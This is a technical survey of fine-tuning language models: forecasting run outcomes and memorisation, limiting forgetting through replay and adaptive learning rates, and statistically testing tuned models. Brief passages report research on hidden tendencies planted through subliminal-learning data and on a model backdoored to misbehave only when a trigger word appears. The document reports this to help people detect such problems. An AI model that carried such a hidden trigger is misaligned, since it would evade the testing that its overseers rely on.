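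If every step costs p, measured in the same units as squared error, the developer should minimise K/c^a + pc. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping point:

c* = (aK/p)^(1/(a + 1))

If a = 1, K = 100 and p = 0.01, the formula gives √(100/0.01) = 100 steps. The remaining reducible variance is 100/100 = 1, an error of about one point, and the steps add 100 × 0.01 = 1, for a total of 2. Stopping at 50 steps would leave a variance of 2 and add 0.5 for the steps, while continuing to 200 would leave 0.5 and add 2, so both total 2.5. If uncertainty fell more slowly, with a = 0.5, the best trial would last about 292 steps and still leave a variance of 5.8.

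The formula has practical drawbacks. The proof gives a limit on how fast uncertainty can fall, but the stopping rule assumes uncertainty falls exactly that fast. The developer also has to decide how to weigh forecasting error against training steps. Estimating K and a takes many runs as well. To check the theory, Luo and colleagues used 1,500 runs for each task at each trial length. They intend the estimates as a guide to types of task, not as something a developer would calculate for each run.

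How much of the uncertainty is irreducible also depends on what the developer records. With the final weights, a developer could test the model directly, leaving only the randomness in the scoring. If the developer logged only the loss, the score could still be uncertain after the full run.

How much a short trial run helps predict the result of fine-tuning depends on the task. In experiments, the outcome of tuning for sentiment classification became clear almost immediately, so a trial added little to what the dataset already indicated. Arithmetic problems from GSM8K needed much longer trials, and for tasks with very noisy labels no trial helped much. TuneAhead's 100-step trial worked well for a multiple-choice exam, but 100 steps may be too few when teaching a model to reason.

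### Which texts the model will memorise

Some outcomes concern individual examples rather than an average score. A company that fine-tunes on emails or private code may want to know which passages the model will later repeat word for word. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) forecast this from the model before fine-tuning. They count a text as memorised if the fine-tuned model, given its first 50 tokens, produces the next 50 exactly.

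They mainly measure how far the loss on a text falls after a single gradient step on that text, starting from the original weights each time. They also use the starting model's perplexity on the text, the size of the gradient, and how well the text compresses. A classifier trained on one earlier fine-tuning run then predicts memorisation from these measurements. They exclude texts that the starting model can already reproduce, because it memorised those during pretraining.

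Researchers fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B on a million texts from each of six sources and used a classifier to predict which texts the model would memorise. The classifier's AUC ranged from 0.900 for chatbot conversations to 0.999 for old books. Memorisation was often rare, affecting only 0.015% of ordinary web texts. In a new run on different web texts, the 1% that the classifier ranked highest contained 94.6% of the texts the model memorised. For chatbot conversations, where about 4% of texts were memorised, the top 1% contained only 7.2% of them.

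Removing the flagged texts reduced memorisation. Removing the riskiest 10% of a code dataset lowered the share of texts that Qwen2.5 1.5B memorised from 3.72% to 1.87%, while removing a random 10% lowered it only to 3.65%. Across the five datasets tested, removing the riskiest 10% raised perplexity on similar text by at most 1.6%.

Unlike TuneAhead, the classifier transfers well between models. When Borkar and colleagues trained it on one model family and applied it to another, the average AUC was 0.924, compared with 0.964 within a family. A classifier trained on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) also predicted what the 14-billion-parameter version would memorise, with an AUC of 0.965 for web text and 0.909 for code, but only 0.734 for conversations.

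Pythia's public training data helps explain why the method works. Borkar and colleagues counted how often short sequences from the end of each text occurred in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. For code that the model already predicted well, the median count was 97,500. For other code, the median was 637 where the loss fell fastest after one step, 223 where the loss fell at a moderate rate, and 114 where it fell slowest. Four of the other five sources showed the same order. The original data seems to affect how quickly a model learns a new text, but a developer can measure that speed without the data.

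Among texts that the model learned equally fast, the memorised ones usually shared far more wording with the rest of the fine-tuning set than the others did. The developer has that set and can check it for repeated wording.

The forecast can be made before training, but it saves little computation. Measuring the effect of one training step takes a forward pass, a backward pass and another forward pass for each text. For a million texts, this takes about as much computation as the single pass of fine-tuning that Borkar and colleagues were forecasting. Perplexity and the variation in loss between tokens need only one forward pass per text, and they reached an AUC of 0.865 to 0.995 on Pythia without the gradient measurements. The results cover only plain training on text and may not hold for instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

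### Forecasting unwanted behaviour

Side effects such as emergent misalignment are harder to forecast because the dataset may show no sign of them. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast them without training. They ran the starting model on each example, recorded its activations at the last token, and averaged them over the dataset. They then multiplied this average by a strength α and added it to the model's activations while it answered test questions. If the data carries a hidden tendency, the answers should shift towards it.

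They tested the method on datasets modelled on Cloud and colleagues' subliminal-learning experiments. Each dataset was meant to give the model a favourite animal, place or leader, though human reviewers and language models had removed anything that referred to it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the intended favourite.

| Intended favourite | Before tuning (%) | Forecast (%) | After tuning (%) |
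|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

Two forecasts were close. The Reagan forecast was in the right direction but missed almost the entire effect, and the New York forecast was in the wrong direction. For the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the method forecast a panda rate of 23.2%, but the rate after tuning was 63.4%. Keyword searches and a GPT-4o review of the data found nothing in any of these datasets, so a forecast in the right direction is still useful.

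The results for safety were also mixed. Before tuning, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of attack prompts. Wang and colleagues correctly forecast that this rate would rise after tuning on each of four datasets, two of harmless-looking instructions and two of code. However, the code sets raised it more than the instruction sets did, the reverse of their forecast.

The choice of α makes the method look better than it would be in practice. Wang and colleagues tried strengths (α) from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a developer who has not yet tuned the model has no outcome to guide that choice. Too high a strength also makes the model produce nonsense. In one test with Reagan, the forecast was about 18% at α = 1, 20% at α = 2 and 11% at α = 3.

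The forecast for pandas took 449 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2,519 seconds (42 minutes) for fine-tuning. For a run of this size, Wang and colleagues' method saves only about half an hour and gives a much less reliable answer than tuning the model and testing it. The method would be more useful for screening many datasets or for very expensive runs. In all these cases, the developer has to know which behaviour to predict.

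### Asking a language model

Experienced researchers often judge a training run by its settings and the beginning of its loss curve. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do the same. They collected 682 real training runs and showed 11 models the first 20% of each run's curve, along with its settings, a description of the experiment and parts of the code. The models had to forecast the rest of the curve.

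The skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the error from repeating the last observed value. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than repeating the last value scores 0. On the loss curves of fine-tuning runs, the best language models scored 0.63 to 0.65, so their error was a little over a third of the error from repeating the last value. The best curve-fitting program, which uses only the numbers, scored 0.55.

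Reinforcement learning was harder to forecast because rewards are noisy. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter 0.13, while one of the other leading language models did worse than repeating the last value. On runs that ordinary users had uploaded to Hugging Face, which often had few measurements, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.31. No method reliably detected runs that were about to fail. The best general method caught 41% of them when allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs.

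More information did not always help. Adding the description and code raised Claude Opus 5's score on reinforcement learning from 0.33 to 0.43 but lowered its score on fine-tuning by 0.19. One possible reason is that a smooth loss curve already provides most of the information needed for a forecast, and the added text was rarely specific to the run. General knowledge about a training method could pull the forecast away from a good extrapolation. Nobody has shown that this caused the drop, and the drop may not be typical. In a separate test of 200 runs, adding the description or the code changed the error by no more than about 7% in either direction.

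A description of the run can help predict its result when it includes something the curve does not yet show. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that froze some of the weights after the observed part of the run. Two language models correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs that differed in this change. But because every pair involved the same change, inferring that freezing the weights would raise the final loss was enough to get all 36 right.

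Examples of similar runs helped more consistently. Adding three complete curves from related past runs to the prompt reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39%. Letting models run code and inspect files cost two to five times as much as a single request and improved scores by at most 0.09. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 918 past runs matched Claude Opus 5 at predicting loss curves, but no small model trained this way predicted rewards better than simply repeating the last observed value.

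These experiments are also a reason to treat TuneAhead's error of 1.47 points with caution. NCPL, one of the predictors Zhao and colleagues tested, scored 0.79 when trained on other runs from the same experiment and 0.28 when it was not. Luo and colleagues divided their runs at random, so versions of the same public datasets could appear in both the training and test sets. The error could be considerably larger for data unlike those datasets, such as a company's own medical records.

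A forecast of the loss is also of limited use in fine-tuning because it doesn't predict forgetting. Even for choosing the run with the lowest final loss, the language models' forecasts did no better in fine-tuning experiments than picking whichever run was ahead after 20% of training.

### Who can forecast what

The table compares the forecasts by the access and past runs they require.

| Outcome | What the developer needs | Past runs | Accuracy |
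|---|---|---|---|
| One benchmark score | Weights | About 1,300 on the same starting model | Typical error of 1.47 points (5.02 for Llama, with 400 runs) |
| Memorised texts | Weights | One, possibly on a different model | AUC usually above 0.9 |
| A chosen unwanted behaviour | Weights | None | Direction usually right, size often wrong |
| Rest of a loss curve | First 20% of the run | None | About 35% of the error from repeating the last value |
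| Rest of a reward curve | First 20% of the run | None | About 57% of that error |

None of these methods requires the original training data. Predicting a benchmark score relies instead on past fine-tuning runs from the same starting model, which show how that model responds to different datasets. A laboratory or fine-tuning service that adapts one model thousands of times can collect these runs in its normal work, but a small company with one dataset can't. Even the laboratory has to collect new runs when a new model comes out.

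Customers of closed services have fewer options. They can check their dataset for duplicates and, if the provider shows them the loss curve, ask a language model to predict the rest of it. The provider could make much better forecasts because it has the weights and the results of its other customers' runs.

A developer with open weights and a single run that takes a few GPU-hours is usually better off completing the run and testing the model than forecasting the result. The developer can then test for anything they think to check, not only the outcome a forecast was built to predict.

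## How can forgetting be limited without the original data?

The standard remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes some of the old training data into fine-tuning. The training program then minimises

L_new + λ × L_old

where L_new is the loss on the new examples, L_old is the loss on the old ones, and λ sets how much the old ones count. Without the second term, the training program has no reason to avoid a weight change that ruins an old ability. With it, training favours changes that improve the new task and leave the old text about as predictable as before.

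Most people who fine-tune a model don't have its original training data. They can either find a substitute for that data or use a fine-tuning method that reduces forgetting without any old examples.

### How much old data is enough

Mixing a small amount of old data into fine-tuning can greatly reduce forgetting. In *Frozen in Time*, Mian, Cranmer and colleagues (2026) studied Walrus, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that predicts how fluids and other physical systems change over time. They fine-tuned it on simulated flow around a cylinder, then on laboratory measurements of the same kind of flow. The second stage raised its error on the simulations from 0.045 to 0.377. When simulations made up 1% of the second stage's data, the error stayed below 0.13, which the researchers count as recovering more than 65% of the lost performance.

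The replay protected only what Walrus had learned in the first stage. The researchers did not replay its original pretraining data, and 20 passes through the simulations had already raised the error on one of those datasets 35-fold, though performance on another barely declined. Two measurements taken before fine-tuning explained 82% of the variation in damage across ten datasets. One is how much the physical system changes from one frame to the next, and the other is how closely the model's activations on the old data resemble its activations on the new task. A developer could use these measurements to decide what to replay, but both require the old data.

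The results for language models are similar. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that mixing in even 1% of the pretraining data reduces forgetting. In *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities*, Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter (2025) taught the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 to solve short reasoning puzzles, such as working out where someone left an apple. They mixed program-generated puzzles with text from a public pretraining collection, with the text making up 5% to 25% of the tokens. A share of 5% to 10% was enough to maintain the average score on eight general tests. Less might also have been enough, since 5% was the smallest share in the main experiment.

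The content of the old data matters too. Spiegelhalter and colleagues left the arithmetic test GSM8K out of their average because the replayed text did not preserve performance on it well. Adding a little mathematical text solved the problem. *Replay on Demand* (Thede and Chen, 2026) automates this kind of correction by measuring during training which sources the model is forgetting and replaying more of those. The method matched or beat carefully tuned fixed mixtures.

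But replay does not always prevent forgetting. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from repeated solutions. In a harsh test, further training on answers alone lowered its accuracy by 72.9 points. Replaying its earlier training texts, at two examples in every batch of 32, reduced the drop to 39.6 points.

### Text sampled from the starting model

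A language model can generate text resembling its training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) used such text for replay. They kept a frozen copy of the starting model and generated text from it, using only the token that marks the beginning of a text as the prompt. Prompted this way, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced the title of a medical trial, a passage about Cinderella and the start of a Python program.

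The first test of the method used a model with 2 million parameters that learned four simple tasks in turn, including adding and sorting digits. The model forgot each task as it learned the next without replay, but forgot none of them when it replayed self-generated examples of the earlier tasks. A 205-million-parameter model, pretrained on web text and then fine-tuned on mathematics, forgot almost nothing whether the replay text was real or self-generated.

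The best results came from a penalty that keeps the tuned model's output probabilities close to the starting model's. At each position in the replay text, the penalty is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the starting and tuned models' probabilities for each token. The penalty is zero if the models agree, and 0.19 if the starting model gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the tuned model gives them 0.5 each.

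This penalty and the ordinary loss push the weights in the same direction on average when the starting model wrote the text, though the penalty is less noisy. They can differ greatly on text from elsewhere. Suppose such text contains a word that the starting model gave a probability of 1%. The ordinary loss pushes that probability up, which teaches the model something new, while the penalty holds it at 1%.

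This difference probably explains what happened when Marek and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Meta has not published Llama's training data, so they used Olmo 3's instead. With the penalty, replaying either Olmo's data or text Llama had generated itself almost eliminated forgetting, but with the ordinary loss, replaying Olmo's data caused more forgetting than no replay.

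Substitute public text has also given modest results elsewhere. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) used web text as a stand-in for Qwen2.5's pretraining data, and this text made up half of the training mixture. The replay preserved general abilities slightly better than training without it, but the benefit shrank as the amount of medical data grew, and the model learned less of the new material.

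### When forgetting returns

Self-generated replay stops working well when a model has little spare capacity for new information. Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-parameter models mainly on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not do both. With a strong penalty it kept its English but learned little Spanish, and with a weak one it learned Spanish but got worse at English.

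They argue that a model can store only a few bits per parameter and must overwrite something once it is full. But they did not measure how much information the models held, and the curvature that builds up in long training runs could produce the same pattern. A developer can still calculate the ratio of training tokens to parameters if the model's maker has published both numbers. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it is about 1,900. Whether a model with that ratio is close to full is unknown, because only one model in the study, the one that learned Verilog, had a billion parameters or more.

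### The model's own answers to general instructions

People mostly use chat models to answer requests, and text sampled without a prompt represents this use poorly. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) therefore had each starting model answer 9,600 general instructions once, and replayed those answers during fine-tuning. They tested this on three models with about 4 billion parameters, fine-tuning each one separately on 9,600 questions about engineering and on 9,600 questions about recent medical articles.

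Fine-tuning without replay mainly damaged the way the models answered. The training answers were short, and the typical response on an instruction-following test (IFEval) shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter urging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence. Scores fell by an average of 35 points on four tests that required written answers, but barely changed on MMLU, where the researchers only compared the probabilities of the answer options.

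The table shows how the results depended on what the researchers replayed. Forgetting is the average drop on five general tests.

| Replayed text | Type of loss | Forgetting (points) | Gain on new facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| Answers from the new task | Penalty | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Unprompted text from the starting model | Penalty | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| General instructions, dataset's answers | Ordinary | 7.5 | 15.7 |
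| General instructions, model's own answers | Ordinary | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| General instructions, model's own answers | Penalty | 2.4 | 15.5 |

Unprompted text prevented about two thirds of the forgetting, and the model's own answers prevented more than 90%. Marek and colleagues may have found unprompted text more effective because they tested Llama only on multiple-choice questions, which can miss damage to written answers.

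The choice of text mattered much more than the type of loss. This is useful to customers of closed fine-tuning services, who cannot add a penalty to the training objective. They could instead collect the model's answers to general instructions before tuning and include them in the file they upload.

The method doubles the number of examples in each training step, but tuning on the medical questions took at most 2.22 GPU-hours per model. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also supports replaying a model's own answers. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this reduced forgetting by 42% to 46% compared with ordinary replay.

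### Reconstructing the instructions as well

A developer can also have the model write the instructions. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) did this with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, whose instruction data Meta has not released. They gave the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so that it continued with a plausible request. They repeated this 100,000 times. Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each wrote three answers to every request. The same three models then scored all nine answers, and the researchers kept the one with the highest average score.

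Llama averaged 39.00 on four general tests before fine-tuning and 39.21 after fine-tuning on a mixture of 83% reconstructed data and 17% medical questions. With eight mixtures that used public instruction sets instead of the reconstructed data, it averaged between 35.91 and 38.81. Most of the decline was in mathematics, where one public set lowered the score from 23.3 to 15.4.

The evidence for reconstruction itself is weaker than these figures suggest. When Llama wrote only one answer to each request and the researchers did no filtering, the average was 38.81, the same as with the best public set. Some of the improvement in the full version may come from GPT-4 and Qwen, which could teach Llama things it did not know. The main comparison also includes no model tuned on medical data alone, so it does not show how much forgetting there was to prevent.

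### Abilities that the replay does not cover

With all these substitutes, a model can rehearse only what it happens to generate. Shi and colleagues show that for a small weight change d the penalty is about ½ d′Hd, the same form as the estimate of damage to performance on the original data, except that H is the curvature measured on the replayed text. A change that doesn't alter the outputs on that text therefore adds no penalty, even if it ruins another ability. Their tests were similar to the instructions they replayed and did not cover safety or long documents.

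In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) tested whether replay also protects tasks that are not replayed. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a classification task and measured its accuracy on four tests excluded from the replay. Without replay, average accuracy on those tests fell by 4.3 points. With replay of one old task, it still fell by 4.0 points. With replay of self-generated examples from four old tasks, it rose by 1.1 points, about the same as with real examples. The model learned the new task equally well each time.

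Broad replay can therefore protect more than the tasks it contains. But the excluded tests were fairly similar to the replayed ones. Both groups included science questions, everyday reasoning and arithmetic word problems, so the result is little evidence that replay would protect very different abilities, such as refusing harmful requests.

Cho and colleagues also let the model choose two of the four old tasks to replay after seeing a description of the new one. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model kept 95.7% of its previously correct answers on the excluded tests, compared with 92.9% when the two tasks were chosen at random. Smaller models chose no better than chance.

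When the number of training examples is fixed, using some of them for replay can reduce improvement on the new task. In another experiment, replacing 59 of 256 medical examples with self-generated replay reduced the worst loss on the excluded tests from 1.6 to 0.7 points, but it also reduced the gain on medical questions from 1.2 to 0.5 points.

Synthetic data can also cause forgetting when a developer uses it to teach the new task. In *When Synthetic Data Hurts*, Murtaza, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to search a library of 34,396 written procedures for AI agents and find suitable ones. After training mostly on synthetic tasks, the model found more of the right procedures for similar tasks but fewer for real ones. On one set of real tasks, the share of correct procedures in its top ten fell from 85% to 65%.

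The researchers then tried four penalties, one of which kept the model's output probabilities close to their old values. With each penalty, the share returned to 85%, and the model still improved on the synthetic tasks. However, that set contained only ten real tasks. The four penalties also gave almost identical results, so something they shared, such as gentler training settings, may explain part of the recovery.

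### Combining real and self-generated replay

A developer who starts from a model with public training data can use both kinds of replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes adapting Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super to Welsh, British culture and work in a computer terminal. About 22% of the 116,000 training examples were replay. About 15,000 of these came from Nvidia's published fine-tuning data, and the starting model generated another 10,000.

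Drayson added the real data after trials on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Fine-tuning without replay lowered the model's instruction-following score from 88.7% to 86.1% and its arithmetic score from 85.8% to 81.7%. Adding self-generated replay brought instruction following back to 88.2%, but arithmetic stayed low at 81.1%. The prompts for this replay were about chat and instruction following, so they may have covered too little mathematics.

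The full-size model kept its arithmetic score (94.0%, up from 93.6%) and improved on instruction following. It also gained 9.1 points on terminal tasks and 18 points on a Welsh science test, though that test has only 50 questions. Drayson did not train the large model without the real data, so the result shows that the combination worked, but not that both parts were necessary. The model's size and the use of LoRA with a low learning rate may also have helped.

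### Lower and adaptive learning rates

The simplest method that needs no old data is to lower the learning rate. When Cho and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at a rate of 0.00001, the model got slightly worse at the new task and kept only 33% of its previously correct answers on other tests. At a hundredth of that rate, it gained 12 points on the new task and kept 97%.

However, a learning rate that is too low can prevent the model from learning the task. Marek and colleagues found that halving an already low rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed but reduces forgetting little further. With replay, they could use a high rate and finish sooner without much forgetting.

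In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead change the rate during training, with a method called FINCH. In plain gradient descent, the most that one step can damage old abilities depends on the learning rate times the size of the gradient. The researchers prove that the gradient is at most a constant times the square root of the loss L on the current batch. The possible damage in one step is therefore at most

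C₁η√L + C₂η²L

where η is the learning rate and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Setting η = κ/√L, for some constant κ, keeps this limit the same at every step. The rate is κ/2 when the loss is 4 and 2κ when the loss has fallen to 0.25. Training thus starts cautiously, when the new data is least familiar, and speeds up later. In practice, FINCH uses an average of recent losses and caps the rate.

The table shows the results of teaching two models facts about 200 invented authors. The general change is the average change across four tests of other abilities.

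| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts (%) | Qwen3-4B: general change | Llama-3-8B: new facts (%) | Llama-3-8B: general change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Small fixed learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| Penalty on distance from old weights | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
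| Averaging old and new weights | 82.5 | −15.7 | 80.8 | −20.2 |

FINCH lost almost no performance on the new task, while the small fixed rate lost more than 13 points. Across two models and three tasks, FINCH reduced total forgetting by 93%, but gains on one test can cancel losses on another in these totals. For example, Llama's average of −1.2 includes a drop of 4.2 points on a test of everyday reasoning.

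The tuned models also became overconfident, and FINCH only partly prevented this. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the experiments used a variant of Adam, so the evidence for FINCH is mainly experimental. That evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

### LoRA and forgetting

Developers often expect LoRA to limit forgetting because it trains so few numbers. The evidence is mixed, partly because LoRA often learns less as well. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), the small model BERT learned several tasks in turn. LoRA reduced average forgetting from 19.9% to 0.6%, but it also reduced final average accuracy from 64.5% to 59.5%. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, LoRA halved forgetting but learned only a third as many new facts.

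When LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning, it often forgets about as much. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the two methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after each had learned almost the same number of new answers. On medical questions, full fine-tuning lost 46.5% of the answers the model had previously got right, and LoRA lost 50.4%. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found similar forgetting with both methods. It suggests LoRA may help more when the new task is far from what the model already does, as in earlier experiments with code and mathematics.

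In the Brazilian healthcare experiments, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and also forgot more, especially how to follow instructions. This may be because LoRA's few trainable directions can add large changes to the weights that full fine-tuning would not make, and these changes can disturb unrelated tasks. Developers may still choose LoRA to save memory, but they can't assume it protects old abilities.

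### Averaging old and new weights

Another approach that takes little compute is to blend the tuned weights with the starting weights, in the hope of keeping most of both sets of abilities. Moving back towards the starting weights can undo some of the new learning, so the developer has to choose how much of each to use.

In experiments by Prashant and colleagues, blending the weights after training caused more forgetting than standard fine-tuning, and Llama lost 50 points on instruction following. They chose each method's settings by its score on the new task, which may have favoured poor blends. But a blend close to the tuned model should forget about as much as the tuned model does, so the choice of settings does not fully explain the result.

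*Forget About It* (2025) repeatedly averages the model's weights during training, either with a slowly updated copy of them or with a fixed checkpoint from an earlier task. It recommends trying this before more complicated methods, but reports cases where replay did better.

### Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, with dozens of settings for each method. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability.

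Reinforcement learning probably causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because many different sets of answers can solve a task, and reinforcement learning starts from those the model already gives. Suppose a question has two correct answers. The model gives the first with probability 0.4, the second with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer otherwise. Rewarding either correct answer can lead to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which keeps their original ratio. If every supervised example uses the second answer, training has to raise its probability from 0.1 to nearly 1. Measured as Σ q log(q/p), where p and q are the probabilities before and after training, the change is 0.69 for reinforcement learning and about 2.30 for supervised fine-tuning.

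Shenfeld and colleagues measured this shift on the new task using the same divergence with p and q swapped, and found that its size predicted forgetting. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. They also constructed supervised examples for the image task that required the smallest possible shift, and training on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

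A developer can measure this shift without any old data, but reducing it directly may not help much. Shi and colleagues limited a shift of this kind with a penalty on answers from the new task, which reduced forgetting only from 28.1 to 20.6 points. The penalty covered about a tenth as much text as their replay did, which may partly explain the small effect.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning still caused considerable forgetting when the starting model had generated the correct answers used for training on the new task. Generating new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting and took less computation than full reinforcement learning.

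Reinforcement learning requires answers that can be scored and a model that gets some of them right early in training. A model sometimes learns more from supervised training on examples from a stronger model. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, this training improved instruction following more than reinforcement learning did, but it also caused more forgetting.

### Comparing the methods

For a chat model, the best-supported substitute for old data is replaying the model's own answers to varied instructions. FINCH is easier to add if the developer controls the learning rate. Prashant and colleagues did not compare FINCH with replay, so it is unclear which works better or whether combining them would help.

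| Method | What it needs | What it protects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of real data | Some of the old data | Mainly abilities the data covers | 1% recovered over 65% of the loss in a physics model (Mian and colleagues); 5–10% was enough for a small language model (Spiegelhalter and colleagues) |
| Unprompted text with an output penalty | The starting model's weights | General knowledge, but written answers less well | Almost no forgetting in mostly tiny models (Marek and colleagues); 9.2 points lost instead of 28.1 (Shi and colleagues) |
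| The model's own answers to instructions | The starting model and varied instructions | Abilities similar to those in the instructions | 2.4 points lost instead of 28.1 (Shi and colleagues) |
| Reconstructed instructions | The starting model, ideally with other strong models | General abilities of a chat model | Average score kept in one 70-billion-parameter model (Ding and Wang) |
| Real and self-generated replay | A model with public training data | Instruction following and arithmetic | One 120-billion-parameter model, without a comparison run (Drayson) |
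| FINCH | Control of the learning rate | General abilities, without targeting any | 93% less forgetting in models up to 8 billion parameters (Prashant and colleagues) |
| LoRA | Only the new data | Varies by model and task | Little or no benefit in several tests at equal learning (*Collaborative Parameter Learning*) |
| Weight averaging | The old and new weights | Varies by task and method | More forgetting than standard tuning in one comparison (Prashant and colleagues) |
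| Reinforcement learning | Answers that can be scored, and some early successes | Most abilities tested | Less forgetting at equal accuracy on the new task (Shenfeld and colleagues) |

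## How can a developer establish that fine-tuning has helped?

None of the methods for limiting forgetting works every time, so a developer still has to test the tuned model. A good test can support the claim that one fixed model reaches a certain level of performance on inputs like those tested. No test can show that a model has improved in general, and no fine-tuning method can guarantee that it will.

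### What a test can guarantee

Suppose a developer takes n questions at random from the requests a model will receive and gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the measured average is likely to be from the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no larger than

√(ln(2m/δ) / (2n))

where m is the number of models the developer tests on the same questions. For one model, 1,000 questions and δ = 0.05, this gives √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 4.3 percentage points either way. If the developer tests 20 checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest score, m is 20 and the margin grows to 5.8 points, because the best of 20 scores is more likely to be high by luck.

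The guarantee holds regardless of the original training data and the tuning method, as long as the developer chose the model, or the 20 candidates, before seeing the questions. The questions must also be independent of one another and resemble future requests. Questions that appeared in the original training data don't resemble future requests, because the model can't have been trained on those.

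A good test result guarantees nothing about how a model behaves outside the test. Two models can give the same answers to every test question and still respond differently to other requests. For example, Betley and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when a request contained a particular word, so a test without that word would have missed the misbehavior.

Without the original data, it is also harder to decide what to test. A developer who knew that the original text included many Portuguese legal documents would think of testing Portuguese and law. Otherwise they have to guess from the model's documentation and behaviour. Testing general knowledge alone is not enough. *CapTrack* (2026) found that robustness and default behaviour suffered most in models tuned on legal and medical data.

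Detecting rare failures takes many test prompts. If a model fails on a share p of requests, the chance that 300 prompts produce no failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. A model that passes all 300 prompts could therefore still fail on about 1% of requests, or 10,000 in a million. To rule out failure rates above one in a thousand at the same 5% threshold, the developer would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

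### Comparing two models on the same questions

The table shows a made-up test of 1,000 questions, on which the starting model gets 700 right and the tuned model 730.

| | Tuned model right | Tuned model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model right | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Starting model wrong | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 730 | 270 | 1,000 |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference in score on each question. Here the difference is +1 for the 100 newly right answers, −1 for the 70 newly wrong ones and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.03, a gain of 3 points. The variance is 0.17 − 0.03² = 0.1691, so the standard error is √(0.1691/1,000), or 1.3 points, and the 95% interval for the gain is about 0.5 to 5.5 points.

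If the developer had treated the two scores as independent, the interval would have run from −1.0 to 7.0, and the gain could have been chance. Pairing narrows the interval because both models get many of the same questions wrong. The interval also depends on how many answers changed. If 200 answers had become right and 170 had become wrong, the gain would still be 3 points, but the interval would run from −0.8 to 6.8.

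These intervals rely on a normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality does not, but it gives a much weaker result, since a difference can range from −1 to 1. The formula in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives a one-sided 95% margin of √(2 ln 20 / 1,000), or 7.7 points, for 1,000 questions. With a measured gain of 3 points, the developer could establish only that the tuned model is no more than 4.7 points worse, and would need about 6,700 questions to establish any improvement.

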